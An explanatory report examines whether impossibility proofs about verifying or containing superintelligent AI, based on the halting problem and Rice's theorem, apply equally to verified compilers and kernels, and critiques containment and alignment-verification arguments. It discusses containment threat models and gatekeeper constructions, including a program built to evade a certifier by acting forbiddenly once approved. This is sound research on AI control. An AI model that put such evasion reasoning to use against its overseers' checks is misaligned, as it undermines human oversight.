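# Do impossibility proofs about verifying AI apply equally to compilers, operating systems and other software?

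## What the impossibility proofs about AI establish

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what algorithms can and cannot do. Its best-known results, from the 1930s, show that for some precisely defined yes-or-no questions about computer programs, no algorithm gives the correct answer in every case. Over the past decade, several researchers have applied these results to artificial intelligence and concluded that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe, aligned with human wishes, or containable. In this report, an "impossibility proof" is an argument of this kind.

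An AI system is a program, and the theorems behind the impossibility proofs hold for all programs. If they rule out verifying an AI, they would seem to rule out verifying a compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) or the kernel at the core of an operating system. Yet engineers have proved a C compiler and an operating-system kernel correct. The parity argument is that the impossibility proofs apply equally to ordinary software, so they cannot show that AI is impossible to verify. Proponents of the proofs usually reply with a disanalogy, a difference between AI and ordinary software that is meant to block this argument. Judging the dispute requires a fairly exact understanding of what the theorems establish and what it means to prove something about a program.

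### Programs as inputs to other programs

A program is text, so another program can take it as input, as compilers and virus scanners do. A general checker for a property is an algorithm that takes any program and always answers correctly whether it has that property. If no general checker can exist for a property, that property is undecidable.

The standard example is halting. A general checker for halting, written Halt(P, x), would return "yes" if program P eventually stops on input x, and "no" if it runs forever. Running P on x can show that it stops but not that it never will, because a program still running after a year might stop later.

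Suppose somebody has written Halt. A programmer can use it in a new program G, which takes the text of a program P and computes Halt(P, P), that is, whether P would stop when given its own text. G then loops forever if the result is "yes" and stops if it is "no". When G runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Halt(G, G) predicts, so Halt is wrong whichever answer it returns. Since this works against any candidate for Halt, no general checker for halting exists. The result goes back to a 1936 paper by Alan Turing, though the name "halting problem" dates from the 1950s.

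Turing reasoned about idealised devices, now called Turing machines, which read and write symbols on an endless tape. His result also applies to every Turing-complete system, meaning one that can run any program given unlimited time and memory. Nearly all general-purpose programming languages are Turing-complete. A physical computer has finite memory, so without outside input it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and whether it halts is decidable in principle. But a machine with a million two-state components has 2^1,000,000 possible states, so it could run for longer than anyone can wait before repeating one.

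"Undecidable" describes a question about all programs taken together. For one particular program on one particular input, the answer is either yes or no, and a trivial algorithm that always prints that answer gets the case right. Even if nobody knows which answer is correct, the case is not undecidable, and a proof can settle it.

### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. By Rice's theorem, any property of what programs compute, meaning the relation between their inputs and outputs, is undecidable over all programs if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether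 a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting.

The proof turns a checker for the chosen property into a checker for halting. Take the property of computing squares, and suppose a general checker for it exists. Given any program a and input i, write a new program t:

```
t(n):
    run a on i
    return n × n
```

If a halts on i, then t reaches its second line whatever n is and computes squares. If a runs forever on i, then t never returns anything. So the checker could be used to decide whether a halts on i. No algorithm can decide that in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

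The same argument works for any other property if the squaring in the second line is replaced with the behaviour of some program that has that property. This assumes that a program that never returns anything lacks the property. If such a program has it, the argument works on the opposite property.

### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues give a proof like the example above, with harming humans in place of squaring. The theorem and its proof had already appeared in a 2016 preprint of the same title. They imagine that people have safely locked away a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted human minds, and ask whether it would be harmless if released. The machine runs a program R, takes the state of the world D as input, and acts on the world according to the output R(D). Containing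 it means having a control strategy that blocks its action when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and allows it otherwise.

The proof splits this task into two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D harms humans and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, disables the run if the result is TRUE and allows it otherwise. The proof assumes, for the sake of argument, that the control strategies can be written in a precise programming language, so it does not rely on the vagueness of the word "harm". Whether Control can work then depends on whether an algorithm can compute Harm.

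To show that none can, they define a third program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

Here T is any Turing machine, I is any input to it, and HarmHumans() is an explicit procedure that harms people and finishes in finite time. Running T on I harms nobody, because a Turing machine by itself has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I.

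According to Theorem 1, the harming problem is undecidable. Suppose Harm gave the right answer for every program and every input. It would then return TRUE for R = HaltHarm and D = (T, I) if and only if T halts on I. Harm would therefore be a general checker for halting, which cannot exist.

So far R has ranged over all programs, nearly all of which are nothing like a superintelligence. Assumption 2 connects the proof to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex, and that R must therefore be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, a single machine that reproduces the behaviour of any other from a description of it. They also assume that D includes all the inputs such a machine can execute, and that R's language contains at least one operation that harms humans. R can then be a single program, because the variety of programs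 is in its input. The open questions about those programs are also open questions about a machine that can run any of them, and Alfonseca and colleagues treat that machine as a superset of the Turing machines for the proof. They support this by quoting Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine.

They conclude from Theorem 1 and Assumption 2 that the containment problem is incomputable (Corollary 3), meaning that "no single algorithm can find a solution for an arbitrary instance" of it.

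They also apply Rice's theorem directly to properties such as "harm humans" and "display superintelligence", and infer that people might be unable to tell when a superintelligent machine had arrived. Fox (2024) disputes this use of the theorem in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, arguing that it does not cover every trait of a machine and that whether a given trait is undecidable must be argued separately.

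### What is proved, and what people conclude

Theorem 1 rules out a general checker for harm. Any algorithm proposed as Harm will give a wrong answer, or never answer, for at least one program and input. That program and input may differ from one algorithm to the next. The proof applies only to checkers that must always answer and always be right. A tool that may return "don't know", or that errs only by raising false alarms, is possible, and program-analysis tools of both kinds exist.

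Other impossibility proofs have the same form. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) considers a judge function that marks each output of an AI model as acceptable or not, and shows that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary model, whether all its outputs would pass. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), gives an informal version that makes the similarity to the halting problem clear. Given any supposed verifier, one can build a model that runs the verifier on the model's own code. The model then produces an unacceptable output if the verdict is "aligned", and only acceptable outputs if the verdict is "misaligned". Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to rule out a "universal alignment verifier", defined as an algorithm that decides whether any given program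 is aligned.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites the 2021 paper and a 2026 result by Agarwal. Agarwal found that checking an alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for Turing-complete architectures, but decidable, though NP-hard, for feed-forward neural networks, which pass each input once through a fixed series of layers. No efficient general method is known for NP-hard problems. Großmann describes such findings as general worst-case results, which do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

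Many writers go further and conclude that people cannot verify or control a particular AI system that someone has built. The Max Planck Society's press release *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, about the 2021 paper, said that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI", and only further down gave the narrower statement that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm. Sawsan Haider writes that the halting problem, Gödel's incompleteness theorem and related results "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment". The 2026 journal article *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* predicts from the same two theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Brcic and Yampolskiy's 2021 survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, groups Rice's theorem, uncontainability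 and unverifiability in one family and concludes that such results rule out 100% guarantees of security.

The 2021 paper supports both readings. In its glossary, Alfonseca and colleagues note that the halting result only rules out a method that works for every program, which leaves open predicting that some programs will halt. They make a similar point about "busy beavers", the machines of a given size that print the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm recognises them at all sizes, but one may exist for any given size, with a complexity that must grow without limit as the machines get bigger. But they also infer that people will, at best, have to live with a small, positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful, and they set formal verification aside as a tool for restricted classes of programs.

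Critics immediately objected to applying a proof about all programs to a single program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes the remark that the containment proof succeeds "but only for arbitrary programs", and *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER at Cambridge, relies on the same distinction.

### A proof about one program

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, usually with a machine checking the proof. A specification is a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. The method is easiest to see on a small case. Masoudi and Dutchyn (2026), in *VeGo*, a verification tool for teaching students, use a loop that adds up a list A of whole numbers:

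```
s = 0
for i := 0; i < len(A); i++ {
    s = s + A[i]
}
return s
```

The counter i starts at 0 and goes up by one after each pass, and the loop continues while i is less than n, the length of the list. The elements are A[0], A[1], ..., A[n−1]. To meet the specification, the returned value s must equal the sum of all the elements, or 0 if the list is empty. The list can have any length and hold any whole numbers, so there are infinitely many possible inputs, and testing can cover only finitely many of them.

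The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step, so that it holds for runs of any length. The invariant for this loop is:

> 0 ≤ i ≤ n, and s is the sum of the first i elements of A.

At the start i and s are both 0, and the sum of no elements is 0, so the invariant holds.

Now suppose the invariant holds at the start of some pass. The loop has not ended, so i is less than n and A[i] exists. The pass adds A[i] to s, which makes s the sum of the first i + 1 elements, and then raises i by one. The invariant holds again, with the new i still no greater than n.

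When the loop ends, i is no longer less than n. The invariant has i ≤ n, so i equals n, and s is the sum of the first n elements, which is the whole list.

The remaining step is to show that the loop ends. The quantity n − i is a whole number that starts at n, drops by one on each pass and never goes below zero, so the loop makes exactly n passes. Computer scientists call such a quantity a variant. The survey *Loop invariants* (2012) calls the two conditions on the invariant initiation and consecution.

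The entire proof fits on half a page. It covers every list because the middle step applies to any pass, regardless of how many came before it.

Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* made this pattern a formal rule in 1969: if the body of a loop preserves a statement whenever the loop condition holds, then once the loop finishes the statement is still true and the condition is false. Turing, who also proved the halting result, had the idea earlier. He gave a paper called "Checking a large routine" in Cambridge on 24 June 1949, according to the Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/B/8*. Wiedijk's *A large routine* explains that Turing used invariants to prove that a program correctly computes factorials using only additions, and a variant to prove that it terminates. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* restates the proof for a modern verification tool.

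Every such proof has a trusted base, which is everything it assumes without proof. The argument above assumes that the compiler translates the loop faithfully, the hardware works, and computer addition is ordinary addition. The last assumption can fail because computers often store whole numbers in a fixed amount of space. Hoare noted that when a result is too large, a machine might give no result, stick at the largest number it can hold, or wrap round to zero and carry on. On a machine that wraps round, the specification has to define "sum" accordingly. Hoare thought one could also prove the compiler and the circuit design correct, which would leave only the reliability of the electronics to trust.

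None of this conflicts with Rice's theorem. Some programs return the correct sum for every list and others don't, so no general checker can decide, for every program, whether it does. The proof above is a finite, checkable demonstration that one particular loop does. Somebody who understood what the loop was for supplied the invariant, and checking the steps afterwards is mechanical.

Rice's theorem limits proofs about individual programs. In any fixed proof system that never proves a falsehood, some programs can be proved neither to have the property nor to lack it. Otherwise a computer could list all possible proofs until it reached one that settled the question, and that procedure would be a general checker, which the theorem rules out. So a proof about one program can exist even though no general checker does, but a proof isn't guaranteed for every program. Gumbau Mezquita points out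 that a system might be safe even if its safety can't be proved in the chosen framework. Melo and colleagues emphasize that there are infinitely many provably aligned systems, which engineers can build from parts and operations they have already proved aligned.

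## The parity argument: the same proof applied to a compiler

In February 2021, a month after *Superintelligence cannot be contained* appeared in a journal, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published a reply. Many press summaries had presented the paper as showing that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. CSER pointed out that if that were true, the well-established field of formal verification would have an impossible goal, and there would be good reason to withdraw resources from it as well as from AI safety research.

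CSER's main objection is that a similar argument could seemingly show that all programs are unpredictable. Its counterexample is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, whose behavior anyone can predict by reading it. Engineers also reason successfully about much larger programs, and CSER mentions that researchers have proved that an operating system was implemented correctly.

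A commenter who claims to have co-written the reply made the point more bluntly in a forum thread, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*. The thread began with the question of whether Rice's theorem prevents one AI from reliably learning anything about another from its source code. The commenter answered that this type of reasoning "proves too much", since it implies that nobody can show any property of any program. An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something known to be false, so it must contain a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet.

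According to CSER, the mistake is to apply a result about arbitrary programs to particular ones. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The analogy is close because a verification proof is itself a piece of mathematics.

A defender of the impossibility proofs could dismiss a program that prints one line as a toy. A compiler is a better test because it is large and useful, and it has to handle infinitely many possible inputs.

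### A compiler with a clock

A compiler is correct on a source file if the machine code it produces behaves as the source file says it should. Call a compiler correct, without qualification, if it is correct on every source file. Suppose that Good is a correct compiler that always finishes. Now choose any Turing machine T and any input I, and write a second compiler:

```
C(s):
    n = number of characters in s
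    run T on I for at most n steps
    if T has halted:
        return code that prints 0
    return Good(s)
```

C always finishes, because it stops simulating T after n steps at the latest and Good always finishes.

If T never halts on I, then C returns exactly what Good returns for every file, so C is correct.

If T does halt on I, say after a million steps, C still compiles every file of fewer than a million characters correctly, but it compiles any file of a million characters or more into a program that prints 0. A short program that prints 1 can be padded with a comment until it is a million characters long. Its compiled version should print 1 but prints 0, so C is incorrect.

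C is therefore correct exactly when T never halts on I. If a general checker for compiler correctness existed, anyone could find out whether T halts on I by mechanically constructing C from T and I and running the checker on it. This would work for any T and I, which would make it a general checker for halting, and no such checker can exist. So there is no general checker for compiler correctness either.

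The limit of n steps makes the result stronger because it ensures that C finishes on every file, whichever T and I went into it. HaltHarm, the program in the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, runs T to the end, and a compiler built that way would hang whenever T ran forever. With the limit, the proof shows that even a checker that only had to deal with compilers that always halt would be impossible.

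*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the same device in a proof about AI agents. In the proof, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper has to decide from the code whether each may run. One rule is that a program must eventually answer every request. Pérez-Acle builds a program that, on input n, simulates a machine for n steps, loops forever if the machine has halted by then, and otherwise returns 0. The program obeys the rule exactly when the machine never halts.

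A failure to answer is hard to confirm by watching, because it looks the same as a slow answer. The fault in C is easier to catch, since anyone who compiles a long enough file and runs the result will see it. But no number of successful compilations can rule it out, because it may only appear in a longer file. More generally, Pérez-Acle finds that watching a program can confirm any violation of a prohibition, but no method of checking evidence can clear every program that complies.

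The proof also relies on Good existing. If correct compilers were impossible, a general checker would be trivial to write, since it could answer "incorrect" every time. Compiler correctness is undecidable only because some compilers are correct and others aren't. The theorem about harm likewise requires some program runs to be harmless. So neither result can show that there are no good programs.

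C can also be a compiler whose correctness is an open problem. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks these numbers in turn and does something forbidden if it finds a counterexample. For the compiler, let T be a machine that runs the same search and halts if it finds one. C is then correct if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so proving C correct would prove the conjecture.

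This has little practical effect. Pérez-Acle notes that there is no known counterexample below 4 × 10^18. Testing each even number takes several steps, so T cannot halt within the first 4 × 10^18 steps, and C compiles every file of up to that many characters correctly. At one byte per character, a file of that length would take up four million terabytes, so C is correct for any file that a programmer will ever write. Whether C meets a specification covering files of every length remains open, but a user of the compiler could do without that specification.

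### Where the inference breaks

The argument from the theorem to a particular AI system runs like this:

> No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is harmless. This AI system is a program. Therefore nobody can verify that this AI system is harmless.

The compiler version has the same form:

> No algorithm can decide, for every compiler, whether it is correct. CompCert is a compiler. Therefore nobody can verify that CompCert is correct.

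CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, so the second argument's conclusion is false even though both its premises are true. Arguments of this form are therefore invalid. The first argument has the same form, so it gives no support to its conclusion, although the conclusion might be true for some other reason.

The mistake is to swap the order of "every" and "some". The theorem shows that for every checker there is some program it fails on. To show that nobody can verify a particular AI system, one would have to prove that every checker fails on that system. The theorem doesn't imply this, just as the fact that every whole number has a larger one doesn't imply that some whole number is larger than all the rest.

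Another of Pérez-Acle's results may seem to supply the missing statement. Suppose a certifier is sound, meaning it never approves a program that breaks the rules, and suppose it approves a program only when it accepts some finite piece of evidence. Pérez-Acle shows how to write a safe program, not much longer than the certifier, that the certifier will never approve. The program contains a copy of its own text, a standard trick, and searches for evidence of its safety that the certifier would accept. If it finds any, it performs the forbidden action.

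The same trick works for compilers. Let D be a compiler like C, except that instead of running T, it runs the certifier on the first n pieces of possible evidence that D is correct. If the certifier accepts one of them, D returns code that prints 0. Otherwise it returns Good(s). If the certifier accepted any piece of evidence, D would miscompile some long file, so the certifier would have approved an incorrect compiler. A sound certifier therefore accepts none of the evidence, which means D always returns Good(s) and compiles every file correctly.

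But this reasoning is itself a proof that D is correct. Anyone who knows that the certifier is sound and that Good is correct can follow it, even though the certifier can never approve D. A stronger certifier that accepts this reasoning will approve D but fail on another compiler constructed the same way against it. Each method of proof therefore fails on some compiler, but the argument doesn't produce a compiler on which every method fails.

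Pérez-Acle also tried the original construction on four simple certifiers between 64 and 409 characters long. Each resulting program was less than 1,000 characters longer than its certifier. None was approved, and none performed the forbidden action in 100,000 steps.

CSER remarks that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle, and that engineers almost never need to worry about whether their programs will halt. Pérez-Acle has some evidence for this from very small programs. In a population of 483,641 programs of one to four instructions, methods that may abstain but are never wrong certified 98.2% for safety. Pérez-Acle also drew 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, and all of those had misbehaved within 123 steps. These figures leave out programs that none of the methods could classify. The percentages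 don't carry over to compilers or AI systems, which have little in common with random instructions. But Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical", and the results fit the view that the hard cases are mostly ones somebody has constructed.

Some computer scientists once took the same view of ordinary software. In 2011 a columnist in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, recalled that unsolvability had seemed "an insurmountable wall" to a new graduate student. The column responded to an article in the magazine arguing that, contrary to popular belief, it is sometimes possible to prove that a program terminates. The article did not claim to have solved the halting problem, because proving that some programs terminate does not require solving it.

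The literature on AI also depends heavily on results about software in general. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* lists source code verification among the real-world problems that are incomputable in the same way as containment. Großmann, arguing that alignment is not solvable, cites Jhala and Majumdar (2009) for the undecidability of non-trivial properties of general programs. That article surveys software model checking, a family of techniques for verifying ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle's list of deployed gatekeepers that work within the limits of the theorems includes several that have nothing to do with AI. One is the verifier for eBPF, the Linux system for adding small programs to the kernel. It admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some that are in fact safe. Another is proof-carrying code, where each program arrives with a proof that the recipient can check.

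So there is little disagreement about whether the theorems cover ordinary software. The disagreement is about what follows from them for one particular system.

### What the parity argument leaves open

The parity argument removes one reason for believing that nobody can verify an AI system, but it doesn't provide a proof about any AI system or show that one exists. Even a harmless AI system might be impossible to prove safe in the proof system people are using. CompCert shows only that compiler correctness is sometimes provable. To learn whether a given AI system's safety is provable, somebody would have to define "safe" for that system and then look for a proof.

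Yampolskiy (2022) writes in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that the only way to definitively disprove the paper's findings is to prove mathematically that AI safety is at least theoretically possible. The parity argument doesn't prove that. A critic who disputes only the inference from the halting problem doesn't need to, because showing that a proof fails doesn't require proving the opposite. But it is fair to demand a proof from anyone who also asserts that people will be able to verify advanced AI.

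Whether verifying an AI would be practical is a separate question. A proof might exist but be far too long for anyone to find, or the only provable specifications might leave out most of what people care about. CSER explicitly draws no conclusion about this. In its reply, it says that it refutes the "computational impossibility" of predicting what programs will do, but that AI systems may still be unpredictable in practice. They can be complex and have unintended consequences, which CSER describes as a great potential source of risk.

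The forum post *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* gives examples of what a proof about a piece of C code could establish. It could show that the code has no buffer overflows (writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it), or that it never runs two motors at once in opposite directions. Proving that no series of harmless-looking requests from the code will ever set off an unknown bug in the database it talks to would require a description of how the database really behaves, bugs included. This difficulty is a reason to doubt that proofs can cover everything people want from complex software, and it doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, the halting problem or AI.

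### How a proponent can respond

One response is to accept the theorem but reject the inference, and use the theorem only to identify methods not worth trying. Richard Lipton, a computer scientist quoted by Yampolskiy, writes that when someone proves that no method of kind X can solve a problem, the right reaction is to look carefully at methods outside X. He complains that people proving impossibility are often careless about whether X really covers all the options. Here X is the class of general checkers, which doesn't include proofs about one program or programming languages designed to make proofs easier. A commenter in the *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* thread mentions languages such as Coq, where any program that passes the type checker, an automatic check on how its parts fit together, is certain to halt. Such a language excludes some programs that halt, but nobody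 has to decide the halting problem. CSER similarly recommends writing code to be transparent and easy to verify from the start.

One can also keep the inference and accept that no software has a guarantee. Alfonseca and colleagues come close to this when they observe that people run billions of programs on connected machines without any formal guarantee of absolute safety. They write that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't start a chain reaction that ends with the transmission of missile launch codes, yet people use their phones every day, confident for all practical purposes that it won't. Yampolskiy quotes a related warning that a software filter placed around an AI would be one more piece of software that nobody can validate. This position is consistent, but it gives up the idea that the proofs reveal something special about AI. It is also too sweeping, since CompCert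 and the seL4 operating-system kernel do have proofs, relative to a specification and a trusted base. The trusted base is never empty, so no software has a guarantee free of all assumptions, but that limit doesn't come from computability theory. Alfonseca and colleagues, however, doubt that the "practical safety" of smartphones carries over to superintelligence, and add that machine learning makes the eventual behaviour of such a system harder to anticipate.

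A proponent's remaining response is to grant that the argument fails for compilers and add a premise that is true of AI but false of CompCert. With that premise added, the conclusion has to follow. Another reason why no method works for every AI system would not be enough, because no method works for every compiler either, and CompCert has still been verified. The premise should also be false of every other ordinary program that somebody has already verified.

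Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal machine. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and questions whether a system that ran arbitrary programs would deserve to be called superintelligent. It also responds to the paper's quotation from Turing. If a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, then people can run any program too, but hardly anyone would call them unpredictable in principle. They choose which procedures to carry out and have reasons for their choices. The comparison gives less reason to think anyone could prove something about such a system, since people are hard to predict in practice, as CSER concedes, and nobody designed them to be predictable.

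## The case that AI is different

Three works try to supply the missing premise, a feature of AI that compilers and kernels lack and that puts AI beyond verification.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification is a fruitful field and that engineers use it for safety-critical jobs such as train scheduling. But they say its techniques work only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs". They argue that a superintelligence cannot belong to such a class, because programmers would write it in a Turing-complete language and give it powerful sensors, and its input would be the state of the world. They think it would be hard to avoid these features in any machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

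They also argue that if very small machines are hard to inspect, a superintelligence must be harder. When they wrote, mathematicians had identified the busy beavers only for machines with fewer than five states, and had yet to prove that the last 40 or so five-state machines run forever.

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, begins with an ordinary piece of software, a sorting procedure. People accept it because they can show, from the way it works, that it puts every list in order, not because it has sorted many lists correctly. Agarwal asks whether anyone could have the same certainty about an AI system's alignment, and concludes that no procedure can provide it in full. One reason is that alignment has no agreed mathematical definition, so there is nothing to prove. Agarwal also argues that certification would fail even with a definition.

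Gumbau Mezquita argues that generality itself is what prevents verification. The July 2026 version of the preprint defines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a Turing-complete system capable of open-ended self-modification. Its central claim, the "Expressivity Invariant", is that any system expressive enough to be an AGI is too expressive for an algorithm to certify, and that any verifier adequate to check such a system is also too expressive to certify. Pérez-Acle cites a later version titled *Algorithmic unverifiability of safety for fixed and recursively self-improving systems*.

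### What a disanalogy has to do

To answer the parity argument, a disanalogy must meet two conditions:

1. It is true of AI and false of software that people have already verified.
2. It blocks a proof about one particular system, and not only a general checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues mention the use of a Turing-complete language, but this fails the first condition, because engineers wrote most of the seL4 kernel in C and then proved it correct. Even if a language lets people write any program, a particular program written in it may be limited in what it can do and easy to predict.

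The phrase "restricted classes" is similarly ambiguous. For formal verification, Alfonseca and colleagues cite a 1986 paper by Vardi and Wolper on automatic program verification. A fully automatic method has to succeed on every program in its class without human help, so the class must be restricted. A person who supplies an invariant, as in the proof about the summing loop, doesn't have to work within a restricted class.

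In 2024, after the paper appeared, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined whether each remaining five-state machine in the busy beaver problem halts, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Coq. The collaborators combined methods that each worked on some of the machines, and wrote individual proofs for the hardest ones. Their success doesn't show that anyone could do the same for a superintelligence, but the argument from size is a reason to think verification would be difficult, not that it would be impossible.

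After these are set aside, five possible differences between AI and other software remain in the literature. An AI system might run arbitrary programs, as Alfonseca and colleagues assume. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from code written for a purpose. It acts in an open-ended environment, where nobody has defined harm precisely. It might rewrite itself. Finally, a proof about it might exist but be too difficult to find. This last difference may matter most in practice, but anyone who relies on it has given up the claim that verification is impossible in principle.

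One recent result concerns individual systems, so it may meet the second condition. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) traces its limit to a mismatch between what a formal system can describe and how much information an individual instance contains. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a long random number has high complexity and a long row of zeros has low. According to the paper's appendix, the argument applies to any sound verification system whose proofs a computer could list. That includes the systems people use to verify compilers, so the result fails the first condition.

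High complexity alone doesn't prevent a proof either. Suppose a programmer adds a line to the summing loop that stores a random number a million digits long and never uses it. The program's text now has very high Kolmogorov complexity, but the old proof still works once we add that the new line changes neither the list nor the sum.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal defines three properties that a verification procedure might have:

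- It is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system.
- It is general if it certifies every aligned system, and its certificates cover every possible input.
- It is tractable if its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size.

The trilemma is that no procedure can be sound, general and tractable, although any two of these are achievable together. A sound and general procedure can examine a simple neural network region by region, but the number of regions may be enormous. A sound and tractable procedure can check a network of fixed size over a bounded range of inputs. A general and tractable procedure can score any system with a learned model of human preferences, but it will sometimes approve a bad system.

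A general procedure in this sense must certify every aligned system, so a procedure with all three properties would be a fast general checker. The trilemma doesn't rule out a procedure that certifies one system correctly and declines to judge the rest, because that procedure isn't general. Agarwal accepts this, noting that certification becomes possible again if the verifier may reject some aligned systems. The theorem's statement alone is therefore enough to show that it fails the second condition.

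Agarwal claims that alignment faces obstacles that ordinary software doesn't. The first version of the preprint, from March 2026, describes three barriers, and a May revision, *No Certificate for Alignment*, describes two.

The computational barrier consists of Rice's theorem and a result about worst-case complexity for simpler networks. Agarwal writes that classical software verification faces this barrier too. Any difference between AI and other software therefore has to come from something else.

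The statistical barrier arises because a tractable verifier has limited time and can test a system on only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that give the same outputs on that set but differ in alignment because they behave differently on other inputs. The verifier gets the same evidence about both systems, so it must return the same verdict on both, and that verdict is wrong for one of them.

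Now apply this to sorting. Let `sort` be a correct sorting program, and let L be some out-of-order list that the verifier never tries:

```
sort2(A):
    if A = L:
        return A
    return sort(A)
```

`sort2` gives the same output as `sort` on every list the verifier tries. If the verifier certifies `sort`, it must also certify `sort2`, which leaves L out of order. Therefore, no verifier that only tries inputs can certify any sorting program. But Agarwal started from the premise that people can prove a sorting procedure correct.

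They can because they read the program. Anyone who reads `sort2` sees the extra branch, however unlikely a test is to trigger it. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system as its input, and a verifier that runs in time polynomial in the system's size has time to read all of the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Limited time does restrict the verifier to running the system on finitely many inputs, but it is an extra assumption that the outputs are its only evidence. Without that assumption, the verifier can tell the two systems apart because their parameters differ.

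In an example from the revised preprint, a system takes a number x and outputs 1 when x exceeds a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned when θ is at most 0.05. Suppose a verifier tries many inputs on a system with θ = 0.05, and the smallest input it tries above 0.05 is 0.0501. A second system with θ = 0.05005 is misaligned, but it gives the same output on every input tried. The verifier could try inputs closer to 0.05, but some misaligned system would still have a threshold between 0.05 and the smallest input tried above it.

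A verifier that reads θ only has to compare it with 0.05, which takes one step and gives the correct verdict for every value of θ. This family of systems therefore has a verifier that is sound, general and tractable. The trilemma doesn't apply to it because the trilemma assumes a verifier that doesn't read θ.

The March version also has a representational barrier. Swapping two neurons in a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, changes the internal activity but not the outputs. A single layer of 512 neurons can be rearranged in about 10^1166 ways. Agarwal argues that alignment depends on internal structure, so two networks with identical outputs could differ in alignment, and a verifier that judges only what a system computes would have to get one wrong.

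Swapping the names of two variables in a compiler also changes its text without changing any output, and nobody concludes that one copy might be correct and the other not. The evidence Agarwal gives for treating AI differently mostly concerns systems that agree on their training data and diverge on other inputs. In one example (Langosco et al., 2022), agents learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the coin was moved, they still headed for the end. An agent that had learned to seek the coin would have behaved differently there. Like `sort` and `sort2`, the two agents give different outputs on some inputs, so they illustrate the statistical barrier.

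The March version also combines the barriers inconsistently. Its main theorem requires alignment to depend only on what a system computes, but also to differ between some systems that compute the same thing. No property can meet both requirements. The separate arguments avoid this contradiction because each uses only one of the requirements, but they therefore concern different notions of alignment.

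### Generality and fixed systems

Gumbau Mezquita's preprint has a separate theorem for systems that modify themselves. For fixed systems, the argument divides verification into two cases, depending on whether the verifier has to cover infinitely or finitely many possibilities.

In the infinite case, the obstacles are Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gumbau Mezquita argues that narrow AI works within mathematical theories simple enough for an algorithm to decide every question in them, whereas AGI needs the arithmetic of whole numbers. A system supposedly crosses the boundary when it can do repeated multiplication, which makes it Turing-complete and impossible to certify.

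But a factorial is repeated multiplication, and Turing proved a factorial routine correct in 1949. The boundary between theories is real, since no algorithm can decide every statement about adding and multiplying whole numbers, but it doesn't separate the programs people can verify from those they can't. Gödel's theorem does guarantee that any consistent proof system strong enough to verify such programs will leave some statements neither provable nor disprovable. That is also true of the system used to verify the CompCert compiler, and CompCert's correctness theorem was still proved in it.

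Gumbau Mezquita's argument for the finite case responds to Melo and colleagues, who propose building AI from machines that are certain to halt. It uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them. For any Turing machine, one can write a statement that is true in some finite structure exactly when the machine halts, because the structure can be a complete record of the finished run. If the machine never halts, the statement is false in every finite structure. So no algorithm can decide, for every statement about finite structures, whether it holds in all of them, or even list the statements that do. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations.

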